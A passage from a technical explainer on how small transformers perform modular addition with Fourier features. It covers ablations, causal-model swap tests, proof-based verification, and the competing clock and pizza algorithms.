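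3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights multiply these two numbers by cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) and add the results. By the first identity, with −*c* in place of *b*, the sum is cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).
4. The network adds these cosines over all five frequencies, and the answer with the largest total wins.

The algorithm places every number on a circle and adds angles. At frequency 14, the number 60 is at 49/113 of a turn and 70 is at 76/113. The angles add up to 125/113, which is one full turn plus 12/113, the position of 17, which is 60 + 70 modulo 113. A full turn returns to the same point on the circle, so the network never has to subtract 113.

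### Why one frequency is not enough

A single frequency is enough in principle, because 113 is prime and so cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) reaches 1 only when *c* is the right answer. But some wrong answers come close to 1. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps on the circle come to 112/113 of a turn. Every other frequency has the same problem with different wrong answers.

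The cosines of several frequencies agree at the right answer, where each equals 1, and disagree elsewhere. An answer that is off by 8 scores −0.990 at frequency 35, which cancels its high score at frequency 14. An answer that is off by 16 does well at both of these frequencies but scores −0.65 at frequency 52. (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56, apparently with two digits switched.) Adding the cosines with equal weights gives these totals:

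| Frequencies added | Right answer | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 14 and 35 | 2 | 0.01 | 1.96 |
| 14, 35 and 52 | 3 | −0.41 | 1.30 |
| all five | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With all five frequencies, the highest total for any wrong answer is 2.59, so the right answer leads by 2.41. A single wave would have to be more than 1,500 times as large to give the same lead, and weight decay penalizes large weights. The network's actual five waves differ somewhat in size, so its exact margins are different.

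### What came from the data and what from trigonometry

The five frequencies, the ten directions, the coefficients and the fits to the neurons came from the data. The researchers chose to analyze the network with a Fourier transform, which is useful only if the structure is periodic. They also chose which frequencies to call key by checking which ones recur after the embedding.

Nanda and colleagues recognised the trigonometric addition formula, which rewrites products of waves in terms of the angle of a sum, in the Fourier coefficients 44.6 and −43.6. The formula is exact, so the only error in the rewriting comes from the small difference between the sizes of the two coefficients, and they measured the effect of that mismatch with the variance explained. The claim that the network treats the angle of the sum as one quantity goes further, because a description that lists the four products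 separately would fit the same activations equally well.

The data show that the network uses five waves, but the explanation of why their frequencies work together is also mathematical and comes from the calculation above. Nanda and colleagues tested the sum of waves by fitting all 1,442,897 logits, one for each combination of input pair and possible answer, with just five numbers, the sizes of the five waves. This explained 95 percent of the variance.

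### Ablations

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network relies on these patterns by replacing parts of it with approximations from their account, or by removing parts that should be essential or irrelevant if the account is right. The loss in the table is the average negative log probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

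| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| replace the 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| replace the function that sets the attention weights with a straight line | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
| keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| keep only the waves in *a* + *b* at the key frequencies in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
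| replace the logits with the five fitted waves | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| hold the path around the MLP at its average | 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| set the path around the MLP to zero | 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
| remove the ten directions from the MLP activations | 5.27 |
| set the path around the attention heads to zero | 19.1 |
| set the attention heads to zero | 24.3 |

Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did not raise it.

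Five of the replacements improved the network, probably because it still held some of what it had memorised early in training. Nanda and colleagues then repeated two of the ablations throughout training. In one, they kept only the waves in *a* + *b* at the key frequencies. In the other, they removed the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised, and removing the key frequencies barely raised this loss. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them raised it more and more, although the intact network's loss on both training and unseen pairs hardly changed. The general method was therefore developing long before it showed in the network's accuracy. The loss on unseen pairs fell only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised part. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, grokking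 is still the setting in which researchers have demonstrated this kind of progress measure most completely.

The improvements are small in absolute terms. A fall in loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ changes the probability of the right answer only in the seventh decimal place. Although removing the path around the MLP nearly quadruples the loss, Nanda and colleagues treat that path as negligible because the loss starts so close to zero. By the same reasoning, the 77 percent drop shows that the replacement deleted nothing the network needed, but it is weak evidence that every detail of the account is right.

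### Other networks

Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights gave similar results with different key frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies raised the losses to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered the losses. The networks therefore share an algorithm, but a researcher has to find the frequencies again for each one.

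Nanda and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, the number of layers and the modulus, and concluded that every network that generalised after training with weight decay uses some version of the algorithm. The algorithm fits some of these networks less closely. In a network trained on 80 percent of the pairs, the sum of cosines explained only 63.9 percent of the variance in the logits, although the network answered more than 99.95 percent of the test pairs correctly. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not have sparse embeddings in the Fourier basis.

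### What the ablations leave untested

The ablations show that the ten directions are necessary, since the network does worse than uniform guessing without them. The directions are also nearly sufficient, since the network keeps its accuracy when the logits depend on nothing else in the MLP activations. This sufficiency applies only to the last step, because the embedding and attention heads stayed in place throughout.

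Ablations like these don't establish which variable each part carries. Every successful replacement either gave a component roughly the value it already had on the same input or deleted something the network didn't need. None swapped in a value from a different input, so the results don't show that changing an angle would change the output as a different sum would, or that the two numbers at one frequency act as a unit.

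The gap is smallest at the end of the network, where a single known matrix maps the MLP neurons to the logits, so a researcher can calculate the effect of almost any change. It is wider in the attention heads and the ReLU step, where the evidence consists of fitted curves. Algorithms other than the "clock" described here, such as the "pizza", can also produce periodic embeddings.

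## The Fourier algorithm as a causal model with predicted swaps

To test the Fourier algorithm with swaps as well as ablations, a researcher has to write it as a causal model. The researcher can choose among several levels of detail, because the same trigonometry can be written with one large variable or many small ones.

### Three models of one algorithm

The three models below all take two numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to 112 and return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The letter *k* stands for any of the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

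| Model | Intermediate variables and their values | Mechanisms | Place in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | S, from 0 to 112 | S = *a* + *b* mod 113; the answer is S | all ten directions in the MLP neurons together |
| B | five phase variables P*ₖ*, each from 0 to 112 | P*ₖ* = *k*(*a* + *b*) mod 113; the logits add five cosines | for each P*ₖ*, the two directions of frequency *k* in the MLP neurons |
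| C | X*ₖ* and Y*ₖ* for the two inputs, and P*ₖ* as in B | X*ₖ* = *ka* and Y*ₖ* = *kb* mod 113; P*ₖ* = X*ₖ* + Y*ₖ* mod 113; logits as in B | for X*ₖ* and Y*ₖ*, the frequency-*k* part of each number's embedding; for P*ₖ*, as in B |

A phase variable counts steps around a circle of 113 positions, so P₁₄ = 22 means an angle of 22/113 of a turn. The network stores this angle as a point in a plane, with the cosine along one direction and the sine along the other. Model B then computes the logit of each possible answer *c* as

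logit(*c*) = Σ*ₖ* cos(2π(P*ₖ* − *kc*)/113).

This version gives all five waves the same size. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equal-weight sum to describe the logits of multilayer perceptrons and transformers. It reports that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, so model B needs more phase variables for larger moduli.

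Suppose the base input is (3, 4), with sum 7, and the source input is (20, 30), with sum 50. Model A predicts that copying all ten directions from the source run changes the answer from 7 to 50. Model B also predicts the result of copying only some of the planes. Model C adds predictions for swaps at the embeddings, where the two numbers are still separate. For example, copying X₁₄ from the source should set P₁₄ to its value for 20 + 4 = 24.

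The models are nested. Marginalizing the X and Y variables turns model C into model B. Merging the five phase variables into one, and then identifying each combination of phases with the sum that produces it, turns model B into model A. If C is true, B and A are also true, so the tests have to establish how much of the extra detail in B and C is true of the network.

### One phase fixes the whole sum

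Each of the five phase variables alone determines the sum modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, it shares no factor with any key frequency *k*, so multiplying by *k* modulo 113 only reorders the 113 possible sums. At frequency 14, multiplying the phase by −8 recovers the sum, because 14 × (−8) = −112, which is 1 modulo 113. For example, a phase of 22 gives −176, which is 50 modulo 113.

A probe on any one of the five planes could therefore recover the full sum. A researcher could even align S with the frequency-14 plane alone, and this alignment would pass the check that inputs with the same state always have the same value of S.

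For the same reason, swapping all five planes cannot separate A from B. The swap sets every phase to its value for the source sum, so model B produces the same logits as on an ordinary input with that sum. Both models therefore answer with the source sum for every pair of inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) shows a similar effect in GPT-2 on sums of three numbers. The causal model whose variable covers all three numbers predicted the result of every swap in every layer, while the models with partial sums fitted only some of the inputs at many intermediate layers. The perfect score shows that the chosen subspace carries all the information needed for the output, but it is little evidence of how GPT-2 adds.

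Only partial swaps can distinguish model A from model B, and with five planes there are 30 ways to copy some but not all of them. The five phase variables have about 18.4 billion combinations of values, of which only 113 occur on real inputs. A partial swap usually creates a combination that does not, making it an off-distribution intervention. Model A has no value of S for such a combination, so it makes no prediction unless the researcher adds a claim. For example, if the researcher assumes that the frequency-14 plane alone carries S, model A predicts 50.

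Multiplication shows how much depends on the modulus being prime. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Every nonzero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, and the exponents repeat after 112. The network's key frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. Since 112 has many factors, some of these phases hold only part of the exponent sum:

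| Frequency | Number of different phases | What the phase fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | the remainder after division by 56 |
| 8 | 14 | the remainder after division by 14 |
| 47 | 112 | the whole exponent sum |
| 56 | 2 | whether the exponent sum is even or odd |

In that network, 56 different exponent sums share each frequency-56 phase, so the researcher can reject the alignment of the whole exponent sum with frequency 56 without running a swap. For example, copying the frequency-56 phase from exponent sum 51 to exponent sum 7 should change nothing, because both sums are odd.

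### Swapping one frequency

Suppose the researcher copies only the frequency-14 plane from the run with sum 50 into the run with sum 7. In model B, P₁₄ changes from 98 to 22 and the other four phases keep their values for sum 7. The logits become

logit(*c*) = cos(*w*₁₄(50 − *c*)) + cos(*w*₃₅(7 − *c*)) + cos(*w*₄₁(7 − *c*)) + cos(*w*₄₂(7 − *c*)) + cos(*w*₅₂(7 − *c*)),

where *w*ₖ is again 2π*k*/113. Three answers are of particular interest:

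| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.468 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.53 |
| 50 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.802 | 0.994 | 0.234 | 1.01 |
| 98 | 0.945 | 0.392 | 0.994 | 0.443 | 0.712 | 3.49 |

At the base sum, 7, four of the five cosines still equal 1 and the fifth no longer does. At the source sum, 50, one cosine now equals 1, but the other four almost cancel. The answer 98 is unrelated to either sum, but it ranks second because all five cosines happen to be positive there. The answer 26 ranks just below it, with a score of 3.41.

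After the swap, 7 is ahead of 98 by only 0.05, and 98 would be ahead if the frequency-14 wave were more than 3.3 percent larger than the other four. The five waves in the trained network differ in size, so the equal-weight model cannot determine which of the two answers the network should give.

The comparison also shows how much information checking only the top answer loses. Model B predicts 113 logits for each swap, and the top answer shows only which one is largest. If the network answered 98, a score based on answers would count a failure, even if every logit were within a few hundredths of its prediction. If frequency 14 had no effect, the network would answer 7 and the score would count a success.

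The same pair of sums gives a clearer test at another frequency. The table shows what equal-weight model B predicts when the researcher swaps each plane alone.

| Plane swapped | Logit of 7 | Logit of 50 | Highest other answer | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.53 | 1.01 | 98, with 3.49 | 7 |
| 35 | 3.58 | 0.96 | 79, with 3.32 | 7 |
| 41 | 3.20 | 1.34 | 72, with 4.00 | 72 |
| 42 | 4.99 | −0.45 | 23, with 2.62 | 7 |
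| 52 | 4.23 | 0.31 | 104, with 3.83 | 7 |

In four of the five cases, a network that followed model B would give the same answer as one that ignored the swapped plane. Frequency 42 is the least useful for this pair because sums 7 and 50 are only two steps apart on its circle, so the swap hardly changes anything.

Swapping the frequency-41 plane separates the hypotheses. Model B predicts 72, whereas the answer would be the source sum, 50, if the plane carried all of S, and the base sum, 7, if the plane had no effect. The prediction is also less sensitive to the sizes of the waves, since 72 stays ahead of 7 unless the frequency-41 wave is less than about 55 percent as large as the others.

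### A test protocol

The researcher first measures the sizes of the five waves on ordinary runs, puts them into model B and keeps them fixed, so the prediction does not depend on the results of the swaps. Nanda and colleagues already fitted these five numbers to the logits.

The swaps can take place at two points, one of which is the MLP neurons. There, the researcher replaces the activation's component in a plane using the DAS formula, but takes the directions from the weights. This removes one source of doubt, because no training procedure has searched for directions that make the test succeed. If two planes are not quite perpendicular, replacing the component in one also changes what the output weights read from the other, so the researcher should check the ten readings after each swap. The overlap should be small, since most neurons belong to a single frequency.

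In the embeddings, the researcher subtracts the frequency-*k* wave at the base number and adds the same wave at the source number, leaving the rest of the embedding unchanged.

Five kinds of swap cover the three models:

| What the researcher copies | Prediction | What a different result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| all ten directions, from a source with another sum | the source sum | model A, and with it B and C |
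| any of the planes, from a source with the same sum, such as (60, 60) into (3, 4) | no change in any logit | the claim that the planes carry only the sum |
| one plane or several, from a source with another sum | the 113 logits of model B | model B |
| the frequency-14 part of the first number's embedding, from 46 into the base (3, 4) | the same logits as copying P₁₄ from an input with sum 50 | model C |
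| the sixth frequency in the embedding, which later parts of the network seem not to use | no change | the claim that only five frequencies matter |

As before, a failure may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong place or the wrong directions.

The fourth swap depends on the whole chain from embedding to output. At frequency 14, 46 + 4 has the same phase as any other pair that sums to 50, so model C predicts that intervening on one input has the same effect as intervening on the sum. Frequencies 14 and 41 are good ones to test first because no attention head's weights vary at these frequencies, so a swap should leave the attention pattern nearly unchanged.

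A test of model C has to replace only part of the first number's embedding. Replacing the whole embedding is the same as running the network on a different first number, so any network that adds correctly would pass.

The swaps in the MLP neurons are also a fairly easy test, because model B's prediction for a partial swap can almost be calculated from what Nanda and colleagues measured along the ten directions. A large failure there would mostly point to errors in those measurements. A swap at the embeddings is a harder test because its effect still has to pass through the attention heads and the ReLU step.

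In model B, increasing both sums by the same amount shifts the predicted logits by that amount, and the researcher can use this symmetry to choose pairs. For example, copying the frequency-41 plane from sum 50 to sum 7 gives 72, so copying it from 63 to 20 should give 85. Each frequency has only 112 nonzero gaps between source and base sums, and each gap can occur at 113 positions. If the network's response to a gap varied with position, that would be evidence against model B even if the average response were right. The researcher should also vary the numbers behind each sum and choose gaps for which model B predicts an answer that no rival model predicts.

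The measure should compare the change in the logits (after the swap minus before it) with the change that the causal model predicts. Comparing the logits themselves makes a wrong model look good, because the swap leaves most of the waves unchanged. With equal weights, the logits before the frequency-14 swap have a correlation of 0.71 with the logits that model B predicts after it, and for frequency 42 the correlation is 0.999. The hypothesis that these planes do nothing (the idle-plane hypothesis) would therefore score well. IIA is still worth reporting, but separately for swaps on which model B and the idle-plane hypothesis predict different answers.

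### Swaps in published work

No published experiment seems to have swapped a single frequency between inputs in a network trained on addition with a prime modulus. The numbers above are therefore calculated from the algorithm, and the network may not match them.

The closest result is in *From Groups to Rings*, where Zheng, Li and colleagues used IIA on transformers that had learned the operations of small algebraic systems. By a theorem from algebra, such a system splits into components that can be computed independently. Across 11 commutative systems, built on the numbers modulo 2, 3, 5 or 7, every network that had generalised reached an IIA of at least 0.97. Errors stayed within a single component 3.8 times as often as expected by chance. This is good evidence that these networks keep the components separate. It does not carry over directly to the network of Nanda and colleagues, whose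 five phases all hold the same sum and differ in which wrong answers they rule out.

Recent work on modular addition still relies mainly on removing frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranked the input frequencies of networks trained on addition modulo 31 by the size of their weights, then kept or removed the leading ones and measured accuracy. It also fitted the logits with waves in *a* + *b* − *c* and removed randomly chosen frequencies as a control, which is useful for the swaps too.

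An intervention supports a claim about a variable only if it changes that variable. The first version of *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) claimed that synchronisation in the Fourier basis helps to cause grokking. The evidence was an experiment that changed weight decay after synchronisation had happened. The revised version withdraws the claim because the experiment never manipulated synchronisation.

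### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

A swap test samples pairs of inputs, so a causal model can pass on every sampled pair and still fail on others. Other work uses the mechanism to prove a statement about every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a verifier program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the network's performance. A good explanation should make the bound tight and the program fast.

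In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a simpler task than modular addition. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right on 99.92 percent of inputs on average. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and copies the number it attends to.

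Each proof has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights never gives more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The other is the result of that calculation for a particular network. The proof must allow for the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something open, which amounts to setting the unexplained parts to the values that lower accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

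| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| brute force | nothing about the mechanism | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9 percent |
| cubic | the network's separate paths, and the fact that order hardly matters | about 2²⁵ | 95.3 percent |
| sub-cubic | also that attention grows with the size of the number | about 2²¹ | 70.2 percent |
| sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding the terms | the same | about 2²¹ | 34.9 percent |

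The cubic proof needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on every such sequence that can be built from an input's numbers while keeping the same largest and last number, it is also right on that input. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every sequence.

The brute-force proof gives the tightest bound without requiring an understanding of the network, so a high proven accuracy doesn't by itself support an explanation. The relevant measure is how tight the bound is for the length of the proof. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs left fewer of the network's dimensions unexplained. Among proofs of the same kind, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention matrix was closer to the simple form that the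 explanation assumes.

A loose bound is weak evidence against an explanation. Some of the proofs that took the least compute to check guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003 percent for networks that are almost always right. This is mainly because small errors add up under worst-case assumptions. The attention matrix is a product of several matrices and is close to its simple form, but approximating each factor separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way gives a total error orders of magnitude above the real one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice. By contrast, if a swap produces the wrong output, the causal model and its alignment definitely fail on that pair.

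*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to modular addition and studies the MLP's ReLU step, which earlier accounts had left unexplained. Its networks add two numbers modulo 59 and have constant attention, so they average the two embeddings. Such networks use what *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the pizza algorithm.

Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron in their main network works at one frequency. They describe each neuron by two angles, an input phase φ that sets which sums activate it most and an output phase that sets which answers it supports. The output phase is almost exactly 2φ, and the input phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. The sum over neurons then approximates an integral:

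∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

with φ running over a full circle and *k* now including the factor 2π/59. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve. Its height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width comes from the neuron's weights. The right-hand side is the wave that model B needs for its logits. In the network, it is also multiplied by a factor that depends on *a* − *b*.

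The explanation lets us check the MLP without running it on every input. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so within each rectangle the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases and the small error in the output phases gives a bound that covers all combinations of *a*, *b* and *c* at once, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of neurons. The bound applies to the absolute-value part of ReLU, since the other part is linear and easy to describe separately.

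| Frequency | Real relative error, over all inputs | Bound on the relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

All four bounds are below 1, which is low enough to be useful, but they are 10 to 20 times the real errors. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancelling, which they don't know how to calculate efficiently. The bounds limit the MLP's error in approximating the integral but do not guarantee that the network's answers are right, although this network does answer every input correctly.

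They repeated the analysis on networks trained from other random starting weights. In 100 of 151 networks, each neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and its output. These 100 networks gave 358 pairs of network and key frequency, and all the measured errors were below 0.1 in 295 of the pairs. The median bound for those 295 was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound.

Models A and B also differ in how much they shorten a proof that the network is correct. Model A doesn't shorten it, because knowing that the network should compute the sum still leaves all 12,769 pairs to check. In model B, the logits depend only on the difference between *c* and the true sum, and cosines are symmetric, so checking 56 differences covers every input. With equal waves of size 1, the correct answer's logit is at least 2.41 higher than any other. The network would therefore be right wherever its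 deviations from model B change the gap between any two logits by less than 2.41. A proof would also need an upper limit on those deviations that holds for all inputs and takes much less computation than running them. The bounds of Gross and colleagues and of Yip and colleagues became loose at this step.

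## Rival algorithms that fit the same periodic structure

Two different algorithms can produce circular embeddings, a few key frequencies and logits built from cosines, so these patterns alone don't show that a network uses the algorithm Nanda and colleagues proposed. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues call that algorithm, which adds angles, the clock and its rival the pizza. They report finding both in trained networks.

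### Two ways to combine two points on a circle

Both algorithms place *a* and *b* on a circle at the angles *wa* and *wb*, where *w* is 2π*k*/*p* for frequency *k* and modulus *p*. The clock then adds the angles, which requires products such as cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*). At one frequency, its logit for answer *c* is

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The pizza needs no such products and proceeds as follows.

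1. It averages the two points. The midpoint is cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · (cos *t*, sin *t*), with *t* = *w*(*a* + *b*)/2. It lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum, at a distance from the centre that depends only on the difference.
2. The MLP takes the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates and subtracts one from the other. ReLU makes this easy, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The result is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · (|cos *t*| − |sin *t*|).
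3. Since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is approximately cos 2*t*, this is close to |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)). The same operation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine.
4. The output weights turn these two numbers into logits as they do in the clock.

The pizza's logit is therefore

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The approximation in step 3 is rough. At *t* = 22.5 degrees, the left side is 0.54 and the right side is 0.71. Trained networks improve the approximation by adding more terms. In one multilayer perceptron that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 44 neurons contributed to a single circle.

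The pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks can compensate by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

### The pizza as a causal model

Model B in the previous section has one phase variable, P*ₖ*, for each key frequency. The pizza needs a second variable, the strength M*ₖ*:

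- M*ₖ* = |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|
- logit(*c*) = Σ*ₖ* M*ₖ* cos(2π(P*ₖ* − *kc*)/*p*)

The alignment uses the same planes in the MLP neurons as before. In each plane, the point's angle represents P*ₖ* and its distance from the centre represents M*ₖ*. The clock is the special case in which M*ₖ* is 1 on every input.

The clock and pizza models can be told apart by a swap between two inputs that have the same sum but a different gap between the numbers added. Suppose a network adds modulo 59 using frequencies 3, 17 and 44, with equal-sized waves. The base input is (10, 10), which has sum 20 and strength 1 at every frequency. The source input is (23, 56), which also has sum 20, since 79 − 59 = 20, but its strength at frequency 17 is 0.027. If a researcher copies the frequency-17 plane from the source to the base, no logit should change under the clock model. Under the pizza model, the frequency-17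 wave should almost disappear and the logit of 20 should fall from 3.00 to 2.03.

Both models still predict the answer 20, so IIA would count both as successes. With the source (13, 46), their predicted answers differ as well. The source's sum is 0 modulo 59, and its strength at frequency 17 is again 0.027.

| Source of the frequency-17 plane | Model | Logit of 20 | Logit of 0 | Predicted answer |
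|---|---|---|---|---|
| (23, 56), sum 20 | clock | 3.00 | 1.94 | 20 |
| (23, 56), sum 20 | pizza | 2.03 | 1.86 | 20 |
| (13, 46), sum 0 | clock | 2.08 | 2.86 | 0 |
| (13, 46), sum 0 | pizza | 2.00 | 1.88 | 20 |

In the pizza algorithm, the copied point lies almost at the centre of its circle, so it carries almost no information about the source sum, and the other two waves determine the answer. In the clock algorithm, the copied wave has full amplitude and changes the answer to 0.

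The researcher can also copy only the distance from the centre and keep the base angle, which tests M*ₖ* separately from P*ₖ*.

### Measures that tell the two apart

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention. Constant attention gives each position the same weight whatever the input, so it cannot multiply the embeddings. They summarised the difference between the resulting networks with two measures and did not run swaps between inputs.

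Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by its spread among all pairs. A low value means that this difference accounts for most of the logit's variation, as the pizza algorithm predicts.

Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of *a* and *b*. The pizza algorithm adds the embeddings first, so its two gradients match, while the clock algorithm's generally differ.

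| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37 percent | 33.36 percent |

Zhong and colleagues also reduced the embeddings to one circle at a time and compared the logits with both formulas. For the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99.2 to 99.3 percent of the variance at each of three circles, while the clock formula explained 75.4 to 75.6 percent. Without the pizza formula for comparison, a researcher might have taken 75 percent as decent support for the clock.

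After this reduction, the network with constant attention answered 32.8 percent of inputs correctly with a single circle, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*. With three circles, it answered 91.4 percent correctly. The network with ordinary attention answered 100 percent correctly with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*.

Part of the remaining gap comes from what Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas, extra circles at double the frequency. Numbers that were opposite each other on the original circle land at nearly the same point on these. Their logits follow −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest just where the original pizza fails. Accompanying pizzas matter more during training than afterwards, and removing them from the trained network lowered its accuracy only to 99.7 percent.

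One result fits neither formula. In the network with ordinary attention, the logit of the correct answer varied with *a* + *b* after the reduction to one circle, although it should be constant under the clock. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the last step of the clock is imprecise.

They then mixed constant and ordinary attention, varying the share of ordinary attention, which they call the attention rate. Networks with a low rate mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with a high rate mostly learned the clock. The transition was fairly sharp and occurred at a higher rate in wider networks. But it was continuous, so some networks may run a clock on some circles and a pizza on others. Architecture doesn't fully determine the algorithm, since one network of width 1,024 with ordinary attention learned the pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995.

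Most of the transformers that answered every validation example correctly did not have circular embeddings. Such embeddings appeared in 34 percent of the one-layer models and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out the algorithms these models used.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

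McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza are two realisations of one abstract algorithm, which they model on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem breaks a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, the modulus 91 is 7 × 13. A sum that leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 is in the set 3, 10, 17 and so on, and one that leaves remainder 10 after division by 13 is in the set 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each of these sets is called a coset. The only number in both is 10, so a sum with both remainders must be 10.

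A prime modulus has no useful cosets because it has no factors other than 1 and itself, but waves can approximate them. Modulo 112, a wave of frequency 14 repeats every eight numbers, so a neuron that follows this wave responds identically to 42, 50 and 58. Modulo 113, eight numbers fall short of a full cycle by 1/113 of a turn, so the neuron responds to 42 and 58 almost as it does to 50. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. It consists of a number *c* and its neighbours in steps of *d*, where adding *d* moves one position around the circle at that frequency.

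They prove that a first-layer neuron whose input is one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b* at the same frequency is active only on an approximate coset. Neurons in later layers are active on combinations of these sets. Their abstract algorithm uses several frequencies. At each frequency, neurons pick out approximate cosets that contain the sum, and the algorithm chooses the answer that lies in all of them. Using several frequencies helps rule out wrong answers because an answer that fits one frequency can fit another badly. For example, an answer off by 8 scores well at frequency 14 and badly at frequency 35.

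The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. For *m* waves of equal size with randomly chosen frequencies and modulus *n*, the correct logit exceeds every other by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this requires four frequencies for modulus 113 and six for a modulus ten times as large.

McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in multilayer perceptrons and in transformers with constant or learned attention, over prime and composite moduli *n* of very different sizes. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely, except for networks with one hidden layer that receive one-hot inputs instead of learned embeddings. Those use about *n*/2 frequencies. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

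Many networks, across a wide range of training settings, kept their accuracy when their neurons were replaced with fitted waves. In transformers, the simple form with one wave in *a* and one in *b* worked well only in the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in the sum. For the modulus 66, which has several factors, networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. But they often learned one such frequency alongside others that don't divide the modulus, so they did not simply learn the exact theorem.

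The frequency counts are good evidence for what the clock and pizza algorithms share. They don't distinguish the two, since both need several frequencies for the same reason. The formula assumes waves of constant size, as in the clock, so it leaves out the pizza's strength factor.

### One algorithm or two

The claims "one abstract algorithm" and "two algorithms" are compatible if they describe a network at different levels of detail. A model whose only intermediate variable is the whole sum fits the clock and pizza algorithms equally well, as does the claim that each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset.

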